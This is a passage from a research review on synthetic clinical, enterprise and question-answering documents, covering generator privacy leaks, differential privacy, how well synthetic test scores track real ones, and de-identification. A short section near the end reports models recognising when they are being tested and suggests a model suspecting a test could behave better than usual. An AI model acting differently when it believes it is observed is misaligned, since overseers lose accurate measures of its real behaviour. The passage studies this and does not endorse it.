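Rewriting also loses facts. Nobody can measure this by comparing a rewritten case report with the patient's own notes, which are not public, but Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, measured it on notes that models had rewritten from real ones. They had three small models rewrite 4.6 million MIMIC notes as "high-quality" text, either whole or in chunks of about 150 words. They then used Gemini 2.5 to check individual facts in a small sample. These are the results for notes of more than 2,000 words:

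| Model and method | Original facts kept | New note's facts that the original supports |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, whole note | 31% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, in chunks | 79% | 87% |
| Mistral 7B, whole note | 72% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B, in chunks | 78% | 94% |

Rewriting a note in chunks preserved more detail but led to more false statements, because the model could not see the rest of the note. The models sometimes invented names and dates to replace those that de-identification had removed, and they confused blood pressure values with breathing rates. The rewritten notes were shorter but had longer sentences, so they lost some of the style of real notes.

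The effect of rewriting notes depends on the task. Programs trained and tested on rewritten notes predicted deaths and readmissions about as well as those that used the originals. F1 fell by 4–10% for assigning ICD codes, which depends on fine detail. The models date from 2024, and stronger ones would probably lose less.

A prompt can also include a few real documents as examples. In *Natural Language Processing for Automated Classification of Cleft and Craniofacial Procedures*, researchers gave GPT-4o three anonymised operation notes for each procedure and asked it to write more. A senior surgeon rated all the generated notes satisfactory, but found them wordy, lacking detail in places and too similar to one another.

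### A model trains on real documents

Researchers make synthetic notes by fine-tuning a language model on a hospital's real notes and then sampling from it, which means picking each new token at random according to the model's probabilities. The model can learn the hospital's abbreviations, templates and habits from this training.

In *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models*, Melamud and Shivade (2019) trained language models to generate synthetic notes, using up to 59,396 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. A clinician found the sections mostly in the right order, but a patient's sex could change between sentences, and one note mentioned "Hepatitis C deficiency". The synthetic notes were consistently less useful than the real ones for training other programs.

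Researchers also trained generators with and without a particular note, and looked for the word whose probability changed most. This was typically a rare word, such as "cutdown", which occurred in only one note, or an ordinary word in an unusual place. In one case it followed a typing error, "should" for "shoulder". Rare details like these could also identify a patient.

### What a generator can reveal

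Synthetic notes can still reveal private information, because the model that generates them can reproduce passages from its training data. Copied text in hospital notes makes such reproduction more likely, because the model trains on the same passage many times.

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, measured how privacy risk depends on what an attacker already knows. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients who saw American family doctors and had at least one sensitive diagnosis. They then gave the model different amounts of information about a patient and had it write a note.

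The table shows how well the generated notes distinguished patients who had a diagnosis from those who didn't. The average covers abortion, HIV and four psychiatric conditions.

| What the attacker knows | Average AUROC | Abortion | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | 53% | 51% | 58% |
| The same, plus name | 57% | 61% | 55% |
| The same, plus some medications | 59% | 62% | 67% |
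| Name, date of birth and details of the last appointment | 74% | 91% | 82% |
| The same, plus the reason for the visit | 72% | 95% | 81% |
| The same, plus the history of the present illness | 71% | 89% | 75% |

The risk rises sharply once the attacker has the date of the last visit, the doctor's name and the practice's location. An appointment reminder could contain all of this, so a relative or a billing clerk might know it. With these details, 96% of the generated notes contained at least one passage of 30 tokens or more copied from the patient's real notes. To check that the model wasn't just predicting from age and sex, the researchers compared these patients with similar patients whose notes were not in the training data. The AUROC was 22 points higher for the patients in the training data when the attacker had these details, but at most about 2 points higher when the attacker knew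 less.

The share of generated text that matched the patient's notes rose from 4.8% at the lowest level of knowledge to 85.6% at the highest. These figures overstate the harm, because much of the copied text was harmless. With the appointment details, 36% of the copied tokens came from templates, such as lists of symptoms that a patient doesn't have.

The AUROC figures cover only generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis in question, so an attacker would often learn nothing. The test was close to a worst case because the notes still contained names and the training had no special privacy protection. Ronaghi and colleagues expect lower risk from de-identified notes but did not test them.

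A hospital can reduce the risk, but not remove it, by releasing only the synthetic notes and not the model, so that attackers can't choose the prompts. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on film reviews and news articles, then tried to tell whether a given text had been in the training data from the model's synthetic output alone. They achieved an AUROC of 71% for the reviews and 66% for the news. The test texts that were in the training data had been repeated several times, which makes them easier to detect. A text had to appear eight times as often in the training data to be as exposed through the synthetic output as through the model itself.

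In this setting, texts that began normally and ended strangely left clearer traces than the most unusual texts. A clinical note with a standard opening and one odd detail near the end would be an example of the first kind. The model memorised the most unusual texts but seldom reproduced anything like them in response to an ordinary prompt.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a computation releases. Let $M$ be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training a generator and sampling notes from it. $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

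$$P(M(D)\in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S)+\delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, often about one divided by the number of records.

Suppose a certain kind of output has a 1% probability if a patient's note is not in the data. Ignoring $\delta$, adding the note can raise this to at most 2.7% with an $\varepsilon$ of 1, or 7.4% with an $\varepsilon$ of 2. With an $\varepsilon$ of 8, a common choice in this research, the limit is above 99.9%, so the formal guarantee is very weak. Actual leaks may be much smaller, because the definition covers the worst case.

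The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If each note is a separate record with an $\varepsilon$ of 2, the $\varepsilon$ for a patient with five notes is 10.

The guarantee still holds if people copy the output, edit it or train other models on it, as long as they don't go back to the real notes. A hospital could therefore share the synthetic notes without controlling how people use them later. The definition applies to any computation, including publishing a test score.

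### Training with noise

The usual way to train a model with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Each step of training works as follows:

1. The program picks a random batch of notes. For each note $i$ it calculates a gradient $g_i$, which says how to adjust the model's parameters to predict that note better.
2. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit $C$, the program shortens it to $C$. This is called clipping, and it means that no single note can move the model far.
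3. The program adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to $C$.
4. It uses the noisy total to update the model.

For a batch of $B$ notes, the update follows the direction

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right).$$

With enough noise, an observer can't reliably tell whether any one note was in the batch. Each further step weakens the privacy guarantee, so the total $\varepsilon$ depends on the number of training steps as well as the noise level $\sigma$.

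This method works worst for rare cases. With $C = \sigma = 1$, the gradients of 100 notes that push the model in the same direction can add up to 100, while the noise is about 1. A disease that appears in only one note can contribute at most 1, which the noise easily hides. Rare words also tend to produce large gradients, because the model gives them low probability, so clipping may shrink their gradients more than those of ordinary text. A hospital that wants synthetic notes because it has few examples of a rare disease will therefore get little help from this method.

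### The 2024 study on MIMIC notes

In *Controllable Synthetic Clinical Note Generation with Privacy Guarantees*, Baumel, Manoel and colleagues (2024) tested private training on 100,000 documents from MIMIC-III. A program extracted the symptoms, examinations and other details from each document and put them into an instruction, for example to write a chest X-ray report that mentions scarring. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 and a small Microsoft model, Phi-2, to answer these instructions with the real documents. They trained Phi-2 without privacy protection and with $\varepsilon$ set to 2, 4 and 8. They tried only one private setting for GPT-3 because of the cost.

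Each generator then wrote a set of documents, and RoBERTa received in-domain pretraining on each set. Training on text from an untuned GPT-3 raised RoBERTa's perplexity on real MIMIC notes, while training on text from every tuned generator lowered it, even with privacy protection. The untuned GPT-3's text was the easiest for RoBERTa to predict, and the real notes were the hardest. Evidently, the untuned GPT-3 wrote medical text in a style that RoBERTa could already predict well, not in the hospital's style.

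The researchers also fine-tuned each version of RoBERTa to find particular details in text. Two of these tasks use clinical notes and two use published research. These are the F1 scores:

| Text used for in-domain pretraining | Drugs in patient records | Social history in notes | Chemicals and diseases in articles | Diseases in abstracts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.868 | 0.820 | 0.814 | 0.868 | 0.843 |
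| Untuned GPT-3 | 0.866 | 0.826 | 0.817 | 0.870 | 0.845 |
| Real MIMIC notes | 0.875 | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.880 | 0.852 |
| GPT-3, private | 0.869 | 0.824 | 0.818 | 0.878 | 0.847 |
| GPT-3, not private | 0.873 | 0.832 | 0.821 | 0.874 | 0.850 |
| Phi-2, $\varepsilon=2$ | 0.869 | 0.826 | 0.819 | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| Phi-2, $\varepsilon=4$ | 0.874 | 0.822 | 0.820 | 0.871 | 0.847 |
| Phi-2, $\varepsilon=8$ | 0.870 | 0.827 | 0.817 | 0.865 | 0.845 |
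| Phi-2, not private | 0.876 | 0.826 | 0.828 | 0.874 | 0.851 |

The real notes had the best average, but they came first on only one task, which uses published abstracts. All the averages are within one percentage point of each other, and the paper gives no margins of error. With an $\varepsilon$ of 2 or 8, Phi-2's text was no more useful on average than text from a GPT-3 model that had never trained on the notes. The perplexity results are better evidence that the tuned generators had learned the hospital's style.

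Baumel and colleagues also tried to detect which notes were in the training data. Their attack did no better than guessing, even against the models without privacy protection. They attribute this to the weakness of the attack, so the result is weak evidence of how safe any of the generators were.

### Newer generators

Later work has produced full-length discharge notes with small open models. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (Wu, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Term2Note, which splits each real note into up to six sections, extracts the medical terms from each and adds noise by replacing them with similar terms. A generator trained privately on 122,000 notes from MIMIC-IV then writes a new section around each list of terms. The system produces several versions of the note and keeps the one that another model scores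 as most natural.

To test the synthetic notes, the researchers trained a classifier on them to sort real notes into 20 groups of diagnoses. With real training notes, the F1 score was 0.570. With Term2Note's notes, it was 0.523 at an $\varepsilon$ of 8, 0.548 at 5 and 0.519 at 2. Notes from ordinary private fine-tuning of the same model, Llama 3.2 1B, gave 0.486, 0.493 and 0.511 at the same three values. These differences are hard to interpret because the test used only 204 notes. Term2Note scored 0.492 with no noise, although removing the noise should have helped.

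Two physicians each checked a different set of 20 synthetic notes for errors. One found no clinical problem in 45% of their set. The other found more content errors, such as a description of omeprazole, a drug for stomach acid, as an antibiotic.

The privacy results were clearer. The researchers planted five invented personal details in the training data, 100 times each. Three of the five appeared in the synthetic notes when the model was trained without differential privacy, and none did when it was trained with differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 8$. Five details are too few to give a reliable rate, and the formal guarantee covers each note separately rather than all of a patient's notes together.

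In *ContinuousBench*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) tested whether private synthetic text can pass on facts as well as style. They wrote a collection of texts about imaginary creatures, with about 200 separate texts supporting each tested fact, and also collected news articles published after Gemma 3 4B was trained. They trained the model on each collection, had it generate synthetic text, then trained a fresh copy on that text and tested the copy with questions.

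| What the model trained on | Correct on creatures | Correct on news |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| The original texts | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Synthetic text, no privacy protection | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| Synthetic text, $\varepsilon=100$ | 13.7% | 20.6% |
| Synthetic text, $\varepsilon=10$ | 3.9% | 5.8% |

Synthetic text kept nearly all the facts without privacy protection, but almost none at an $\varepsilon$ of 10. Even at that setting, the text still resembled the originals. The creature texts scored 0.73 for similarity, where 1 is the most similar, compared with 0.83 without privacy protection. A model trained privately on the original texts, with no synthetic step, answered almost as poorly, so the facts are lost mainly during private training. The researchers suspect clipping is responsible.

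This probably explains why the two hospital studies found so little loss. Finding drug names or sorting notes into 20 broad groups mostly requires knowing how notes look, and private training preserves that. If a hospital wanted to pass on information from its notes about a new treatment, most of that information would probably be lost, even if hundreds of patients had received the treatment.

### Private Evolution

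Private fine-tuning requires access to a model's parameters, which the providers of most leading models don't give. Private Evolution needs only the ability to send prompts. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023) introduced it for images, and Xie, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2*, adapted it to text. It works like selective breeding:

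1. A model writes a large set of candidate documents from a general prompt, such as a request for a discharge summary.
2. A second program turns every candidate and every real document into an embedding, so that similar texts are close together.
3. For each real document, the program finds the nearest candidate and adds one to that candidate's count.
4. It adds random noise to every count and keeps the candidates with the highest totals.
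5. The model writes variations of these, and the process repeats from step 2, for example ten times.

If $\phi$ is the embedding, $x$ a real document and $s_j$ a candidate, the noisy count for candidate $j$ is

$$h_j = \#\{x : s_j \text{ is the candidate nearest to } x \text{ under } \phi\} + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

Each real document adds one to a single count per round, so moderate noise is enough to hide whether the document was included. As in private training, each extra round weakens the privacy guarantee. If the noise is typically about 10, a candidate nearest to 60 real notes will almost certainly survive, but one nearest to a single note about a rare disease looks the same as one nearest to none. The hospital can do the comparisons on its own computers, so the company that runs the generator sees only synthetic text.

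Xie and colleagues compared Private Evolution with private fine-tuning using the same GPT-2 models. Private Evolution sometimes matched or beat private fine-tuning, and it improved further with stronger models such as GPT-3.5. They tested the methods on business reviews, peer reviews and medical abstracts, which are public genres that a model can already write.

Private Evolution does much worse on unfamiliar material, because it can only select from what the generator produces. In *ContinuousBench*, models trained on its output answered 0.2% of the questions about imaginary creatures correctly, compared with 1.0% for models with no extra training. In the Term2Note study, physicians comparing pairs of notes preferred Private Evolution's only 12% of the time and Term2Note's more than half the time. Both studies used generators with only about a billion parameters, so a leading model would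 probably write better notes. But even a leading model can't produce a hospital's private codes, and the counts only show which of its outputs came closest to the real notes.

In an example from *MAPLE* (Chien, Hu and colleagues, 2026), all the candidates are restaurant reviews about pizza, and repeated rewording is unlikely to produce a review of a Japanese restaurant. *MAPLE* improves the starting point by adding a noisy summary of the real documents' contents and a few complete examples to the first prompt. On scientific abstracts and peer reviews, this gave better results than ordinary Private Evolution at every privacy setting and needed fewer rounds. Either addition alone helped only a little. The examples came from a pool of 50 real texts outside the privacy guarantee, so a hospital using this method would need patients willing to donate their notes, or staff to write examples by hand.

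## Whether scores on synthetic documents predict scores on real ones

A test on synthetic documents can predict roughly what score a model would get on real ones, which a hospital needs to know before it uses the model on patients' notes. It can also rank several models correctly, which is enough for a hospital that has already decided to buy one of them. A test can do either without doing the other.

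Suppose five models take a synthetic test and a real one:

| Model | Synthetic documents | Real documents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 |
| B | 88 | 66 |
| C | 85 | 58 |
| D | 80 | 61 |
| E | 70 | 40 |

The averages are 82.6 and 57, so the synthetic test overstates performance by 25.6 points. To compare the orders, take each of the ten possible pairs of models and check whether both tests prefer the same one. They agree on seven pairs and disagree on three (A and B, A and D, C and D). Kendall's tau turns this into a number between −1, for opposite orders, and 1, for identical ones:

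$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreements}-\text{disagreements}}{\text{pairs}} = \frac{7-3}{10} = 0.4$$

A buyer who trusted the synthetic test would choose model A, which comes third on real documents, six points behind B. A tau of 0.4 from five models is also weak evidence that the two tests are related, because random rankings would agree at least this well 24% of the time. Published comparisons mostly involve three to eight models, so many of their correlations are just as uncertain.

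### Synthetic and real pathology reports

Few studies have run the same models on synthetic and real versions of one clinical task. According to *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a systematic review, 21 of 31 studies in that field used synthetic or curated cases.

The clearest comparison comes from Hart and Bergamaschi (2026), in *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*. They tested seven models on extracting facts, such as tumour type, from breast cancer pathology reports. The synthetic test had 864 cases, and the real one had 6,651 facts that experts had marked in 90 reports from one institution.

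Their headline comparison sets accuracy on the synthetic cases, which gives credit for correctly leaving a field blank, against recall on the real reports, which doesn't. Using recall for both is fairer:

| Model | Recall, synthetic | Recall, real | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 87.7% | 10.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 96.4% | 83.7% | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 95.1% | 77.6% | 17.5 |
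| Gemma 3 27B | 94.7% | 77.3% | 17.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93.3% | 70.4% | 22.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92.0% | 67.3% | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.2% | 61.8% | 28.4 |

The seven models ranked in the same order on both tests (tau = 1), which would happen by chance only once in 5,040 times. But the synthetic scores were much too high, and they understated the differences between models. The best and worst models were 7.6 points apart on synthetic cases and 25.9 points apart on real reports. With only the synthetic results, a hospital might reasonably have bought the cheapest model because the gap looked small.

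The two tests also differed in ways besides the origin of the text. The synthetic cases were short snippets, and some look like a program's output, such as "Tumor Site (Note B): At least:. nan. Found number 8". With the real reports, the system first had to extract the right passage, which may explain some of the drop in scores.

The rankings may not match for other clinical documents, because these reports all concerned one disease and followed a standard template. *Measuring the gap*, a study of training small de-identification programs on synthetic notes, says that some earlier studies found synthetic notes approximate real ones well enough, while others found that they miss the habits of particular institutions.

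### Synthetic questions about real documents

Outside medicine, most of the available comparisons use real documents with synthetic questions, so they don't measure any error that synthetic documents would add.

*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested systems that search a collection of documents and write an answer from what they find. It used two public collections and two from the software company Pega, each with about 100 human questions and 100 synthetic ones written by GPT-4o. The human questions about Pega's documents came from real conversations with its internal chatbots.

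When four systems differed only in how they retrieved text, the two sets of questions usually produced similar rankings. The average tau ranged from 0.84 for one measure of word overlap to 0.08 for a measure of how well the search ranked relevant passages. When five systems differed in their language model, the rankings often disagreed, and some taus were negative. The synthetic test was therefore less reliable for choosing a language model than for choosing a retrieval method.

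The human questions are also an imperfect standard. Experts produced the reference answers for the Pega collections by editing the chatbots' answers, which may favour models with a similar style. In addition, all five models are old.

Synthetic questions can also mislead about how well search works. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) studied a chatbot for a university faculty in Warsaw, using 1,851 questions generated from its documents and 322 collected from 89 students. Only 165 of the students' questions could be matched to a single page. The table shows how often each search method put the right page among its top five results.

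| Search method | Synthetic questions | Students' questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| By meaning, ChromaDB | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| By meaning, Qdrant | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| By meaning and keywords, Qdrant | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

The slowest method scored highest on synthetic questions but had no advantage on the students' questions. Synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words, which gave the keyword search many words to match, while students' questions averaged 6.8 words and included ones like "Timetable?". Students also repeatedly asked about the same few pages. A program that returned the five most requested pages for every question would have scored 54.5%, as high as the best search method.

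Synthetic questions worked better in tests of general knowledge. *YourBench* (2025) generated new versions of seven subjects from MMLU, a public multiple-choice test, and ran eight models on the old and new versions. Ranked by average score, the models came in the same order on both versions. But across the 56 combinations of model and subject, the rank correlation was only 0.30. A company's one narrow task is more like a single subject than the average of all seven. The synthetic questions were also harder than the originals, so synthetic tests don't always overstate performance.

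How well synthetic scores predict real ones also depends on which model writes the questions. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), models ranked almost the same on questions written by Llama 4 Maverick as on human-written ones, with a rank correlation of 0.92. GPT-4.1 mini wrote one set so easy that every model scored close to 100%, and the correlation between scores on that set and scores on the human-written questions was 0.28.

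### How synthetic tests go wrong

#### Records without mistakes

Synthetic records seldom contain the outdated and contradictory entries that a model has to sort out in real ones. For *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) built records for 1,268 artificial patients from exam questions and other public teaching material. A program copies earlier diagnoses into each patient's later notes, but only correct ones. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark does not deliberately simulate missing information, contradictions or documentation errors. *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models* lists similar flaws, along with non-standard abbreviations, as probably missing from its synthetic cancer records, and describes its high accuracy as an upper bound.

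#### Facts that all fit the question

A synthetic document is often written only to test one question, so it contains the answer and little that could confuse a model. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, a tutorial on psychiatric notes, shows how to detect patients who aren't taking their medication. Real patients with serious mental illness often take several drugs, but each synthetic patient takes only one antipsychotic, so a model that finds a missed dose can't attribute it to the wrong antipsychotic. The tutorial presents its scores as a check that the method works, not as an estimate of clinical performance.

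#### The wrong genre

A model that writes synthetic documents in a genre it has never trained on has to imitate that genre from related public text. In *Almost Clinical*, Sharoff, Baker and colleagues (2026) had small Llama and Mistral models write more than 100,000 British mental-health records, and a professor of mental health nursing reviewed a sample. The structure and terminology were mostly right. But letters between specialists explained what a common type of antidepressant is, some care plans contained phrases from court evidence, and some records mentioned "antipsychotics" without naming the drug.

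The researchers think the models drew on research papers, textbooks and court submissions because their training data probably contained no real records. If so, a test made from the synthetic records would replace the missing genre with public genres that models have already been trained on, and could hide the performance gap it was meant to measure. Larger generators would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

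#### Realistic appearance

Synthetic documents that look real don't guarantee realistic scores. Ten physicians each tried to tell five of the Synthetic Hospital charts from five real ones, and they were right 53% of the time, close to guessing. But they saw the real charts only after a program had converted them to the synthetic format, spelling out abbreviated laboratory results and medication codes and cutting long X-ray and scan reports down to their conclusions.

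Scoring can be unrealistic even when the charts are realistic. On the benchmark's task of summarising a patient's record, models had F1 scores of 0.39 to 0.55, while seven physicians averaged 0.05 on a small subset. The physicians presumably wrote short summaries, and the scoring rewards listing every key finding, so a high score may not mean that a doctor would find the summary useful.

#### Favouring the generator

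Models can also do better on tests they wrote themselves. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had models generate translation tests and grade the answers. Each model ranked itself first. Both the generated text and the grading contributed to this bias, and making the text more varied only partly reduced it. *Silencer* (2025), which used seven models as both generators and test-takers, also found several causes of this bias.

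Park and colleagues tested whether their benchmark favoured Kimi 2.5, the model that had written its notes. They had GPT 5.3 rewrite the records of 100 patients from the same facts, then tested four models on both versions. Kimi did no worse relative to the other models on the rewritten records, and GPT 5.3 scored slightly to clearly lower on its own version in all four tasks. This is good evidence that the writing style didn't favour the model that wrote the notes. However, Kimi had also extracted the diagnoses and findings behind the correct answers, and these stayed the same in both versions, so the experiment could not show whether that step helped Kimi. Kimi had the best score of ten models on diagnosis.

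### Simulated workplaces

Companies rarely release their emails and chats, so researchers have built artificial companies in which AI agents perform office tasks. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) simulates a small software firm. *TheMCPCompany* (2025), which builds on it, explains that the agent uses a chat service, a file store, a project tracker and a code repository, all filled with prepared data. Language models play the agent's colleagues.

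Two other simulations come from Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers. In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) filled two copies of this software with about 84,000 invented records, one copy for a firm that sells to businesses and one for a firm that sells to consumers. GPT-4o generated the records, using the structure of Salesforce's real databases.

In *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called HERB by starting from the questions. Experts wrote 41 question templates, including one asking which proposed features a team never built. They also designed typical sequences of events, such as a manager sharing a plan and colleagues commenting on it. GPT-4o turned these into 33,632 Slack messages, 321 meeting transcripts and other documents. To keep the facts from all fitting the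 question, the researchers added misleading material and 699 questions that the documents could not answer.

CRMArena-Pro had the strongest check on realism. Professionals who use CRM software each tried five tasks and then rated the simulation. About 67% found the business version realistic or highly realistic, and 62% said the same of the consumer version. Experts designed HERB's questions and events, which makes the tasks plausible but doesn't show that the messages read like real ones. Huang and colleagues list TheAgentCompany as having no expert validation, though they built a competing benchmark.

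These are the best results in the original papers:

| Benchmark and task | Best system | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, office tasks | Best agent tested | 30% |
| CRMArena-Pro, complete request given at once | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% |
| CRMArena-Pro, details revealed in conversation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% |
| HERB, agent searches all documents | GPT-4o | 33 out of 100 |
| HERB, all documents on one product in the prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77 out of 100 |

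None of these papers tests the leading models of late 2026, which are far better at long tasks, so the scores don't show what current models can do. The differences between conditions are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 25 on HERB when it had to search everything, 77 when given all the documents on one product, and 86 when given only the relevant evidence. It could evidently use the company's messages once it had them, so its low score came mainly from failing to find them.

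GPT-4o did not obviously benefit from having written the records. It scored below 30% on CRMArena-Pro. It was the best agent on HERB, where it also graded the answers, but its lead came from questions whose answer is a company's name, which left little room for it to favor its own style when grading.

Simulated people also introduce error. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing customers with 451 real people on the same 165 tasks. The models were more cooperative and more alike than the people, gave more information at the start, and objected less when something went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a similar study in four countries, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers underestimated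 agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

No published study appears to have run the same agents in both a simulated workplace and a real one, so the correlation between simulated and real scores is unknown for all of these benchmarks.

### Whether models recognise artificial documents

Models can often tell that a document is artificial, at least when asked. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studied models trained on generated documents that contained invented facts. The researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B to rate how artificial 40 of these documents looked. On most subjects it rated them highly artificial, often nearly as artificial as documents that carried an explicit warning. Revising the documents further made them look more artificial to Claude 4 Sonnet.

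Models sometimes bring up the possibility of a test without being asked. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites Claude 3 Opus, which remarked that it seemed to be taking a test when it was asked to retrieve a fact from a long text. The paper also cites a study in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of its alignment and often identified their exact purpose.

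A model's score doesn't necessarily change when it recognises a test. In *Believe It or Not*, the artificial look of the documents did not strongly affect what models learned from them. No published study appears to measure whether a model reads a clinical note or an email less accurately, or more carefully, when it thinks the document is fake. The risk of a misleading score is probably greater in tests of behaviour, such as whether an agent will reveal a customer's details, because a model that suspects a test could behave better than usual. Researchers could check by giving models matched real and synthetic documents and comparing how often they mention a test and how they then behave.

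### Checking a synthetic test

An organisation that has some real documents can find out how far to trust a synthetic test:

1. Draw a random sample of real documents and real questions, including questions that the documents can't answer. Compare their length, topics and share of answerable questions with the synthetic set. Kucia and Gawlik found large differences on such measures, which require no test of the system.
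2. Run several models on both sets with the same prompts and scoring. At least one should come from a different family than the generator.
3. Publish the difference in scores and Kendall's tau, along with the number of models and documents.
4. Estimate how much of the disagreement in order is chance. *BenchBrowser* (2026) draws two random subsamples of the same size from one test and calculates tau between them. If two samples of real documents agree with each other at only 0.5, a tau of 0.4 between synthetic and real documents is not much worse.
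5. Limit any claim to the models and tasks in the comparison, and repeat it for new ones.

A small sample of real documents can show whether the synthetic scores are about right. With one question on each of 100 real documents, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points. That is enough to detect a 30-point overstatement like model A's in the first example, but not to tell whether A or B is better. An organisation that can label only 100 documents may have to describe the top few models as tied.

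## Testing on real documents where they are kept

An organisation that wants a model tested on its real documents can release them with identifying details removed, lend them to researchers under an agreement, or keep them and run the test itself. AI providers can also test models on the large amount of confidential text their users have already sent them.

### De-identification

Safe Harbor is one of two ways US hospitals can de-identify a record under the federal rule reproduced in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*. The hospital must remove 18 kinds of identifier belonging to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These include names, telephone numbers, record numbers, dates more exact than a year, and places smaller than a state, except for the first three digits of most zip codes. The last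 kind is "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining details could identify someone.

The second way is expert determination, in which a person with suitable statistical training decides that the risk of the expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small" and documents the analysis. The expert can leave in details that Safe Harbor forbids, such as exact dates, if the risk stays low enough. Once a record meets either standard, the privacy rule no longer restricts its use. HHS, the US health department, says both methods leave some risk even when a hospital applies them properly.

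A de-identification program finds identifiers and replaces each one with either a label such as "[NAME]" or a realistic substitute called a surrogate. Surrogates help hide any identifiers the program misses. If a note contains 20 names and the program misses one, the real name is obvious among 19 labels but hard to pick out from 19 invented names. Surrogates also need to be consistent. If "Maria Lopez" becomes "Anna Reed" in one note and "Joan Pike" in the next, a reader can't follow the patient through the record. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) describes a tool that uses a key to give the same identifier the same surrogate every time.

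#### Miss rates

A program that works well at one hospital can fail at another. According to *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), one trained model found only 39% of the names in nursing notes from an unfamiliar source, while simpler tools that look words up in dictionaries found 97%.

Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, tested 12 systems on 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital, in which annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. These are some of the results:

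| System | Identifiers removed | Removals that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Search patterns only | 57% | 96% |
| Search patterns and a general name-finder | 77% | 34% |
| TiDE, built for clinical notes | 76% | 80% |
| OpenMed PII, built for personal details | 80% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98% | 70% |

TiDE normally also receives a list of each patient's real details. The researchers withheld the list to treat all the systems alike, so TiDE probably does better in practice than it did in this test.

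Even Sonnet 4.6 missed 211 identifiers, or about two per note. Of these, 61 were local details, mostly abbreviations for the hospital (such as "TCH") and names of its buildings. When the researchers named four kinds of local detail in the prompt, these misses fell to 13, but the model also removed more text it should have kept.

The language models also removed 414 apparent identifiers that the annotators had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 of them, from the notes with the most disagreement, and confirmed every one. If the rest are real too, the annotators missed about 7% of the identifiers, so a hospital can't assume that manual marking finds them all.

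To get these results, the hospital let commercial models process the original notes through Amazon's cloud, under a contract that bars keeping the text or training on it. A hospital with a similar contract could test the same models on its original notes and might not need to de-identify them.

#### Re-identification

A note can identify someone even after a program has removed everything on the Safe Harbor list. Safe Harbor would allow a note to describe a 16-year-old trapeze artist in Wyoming with a rare bone tumour, whom many people there might recognise. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paradox of De-identification* that Safe Harbor was designed for tables and overlooks the clues that remain in free text.

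Palacios and colleagues cite a study of Washington State hospital discharge data that contained no names or addresses. The researchers used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records. The data included the hospital and the attending doctor, so the risk should be lower where a program has removed both. But a clinical note contains far more personal detail than a row of discharge data.

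### How de-identification changes a test

De-identification can make a document harder to use. In the notes of MIMIC-IV, three underscores replace each removed detail, so a model can't tell whether a gap was a name or a date. If a note originally said that a patient took an antibiotic from 3 to 10 March, a model can't work out how long the treatment lasted. Moving all of a patient's dates by the same number of days preserves the interval, but it can put a winter flu outbreak in July.

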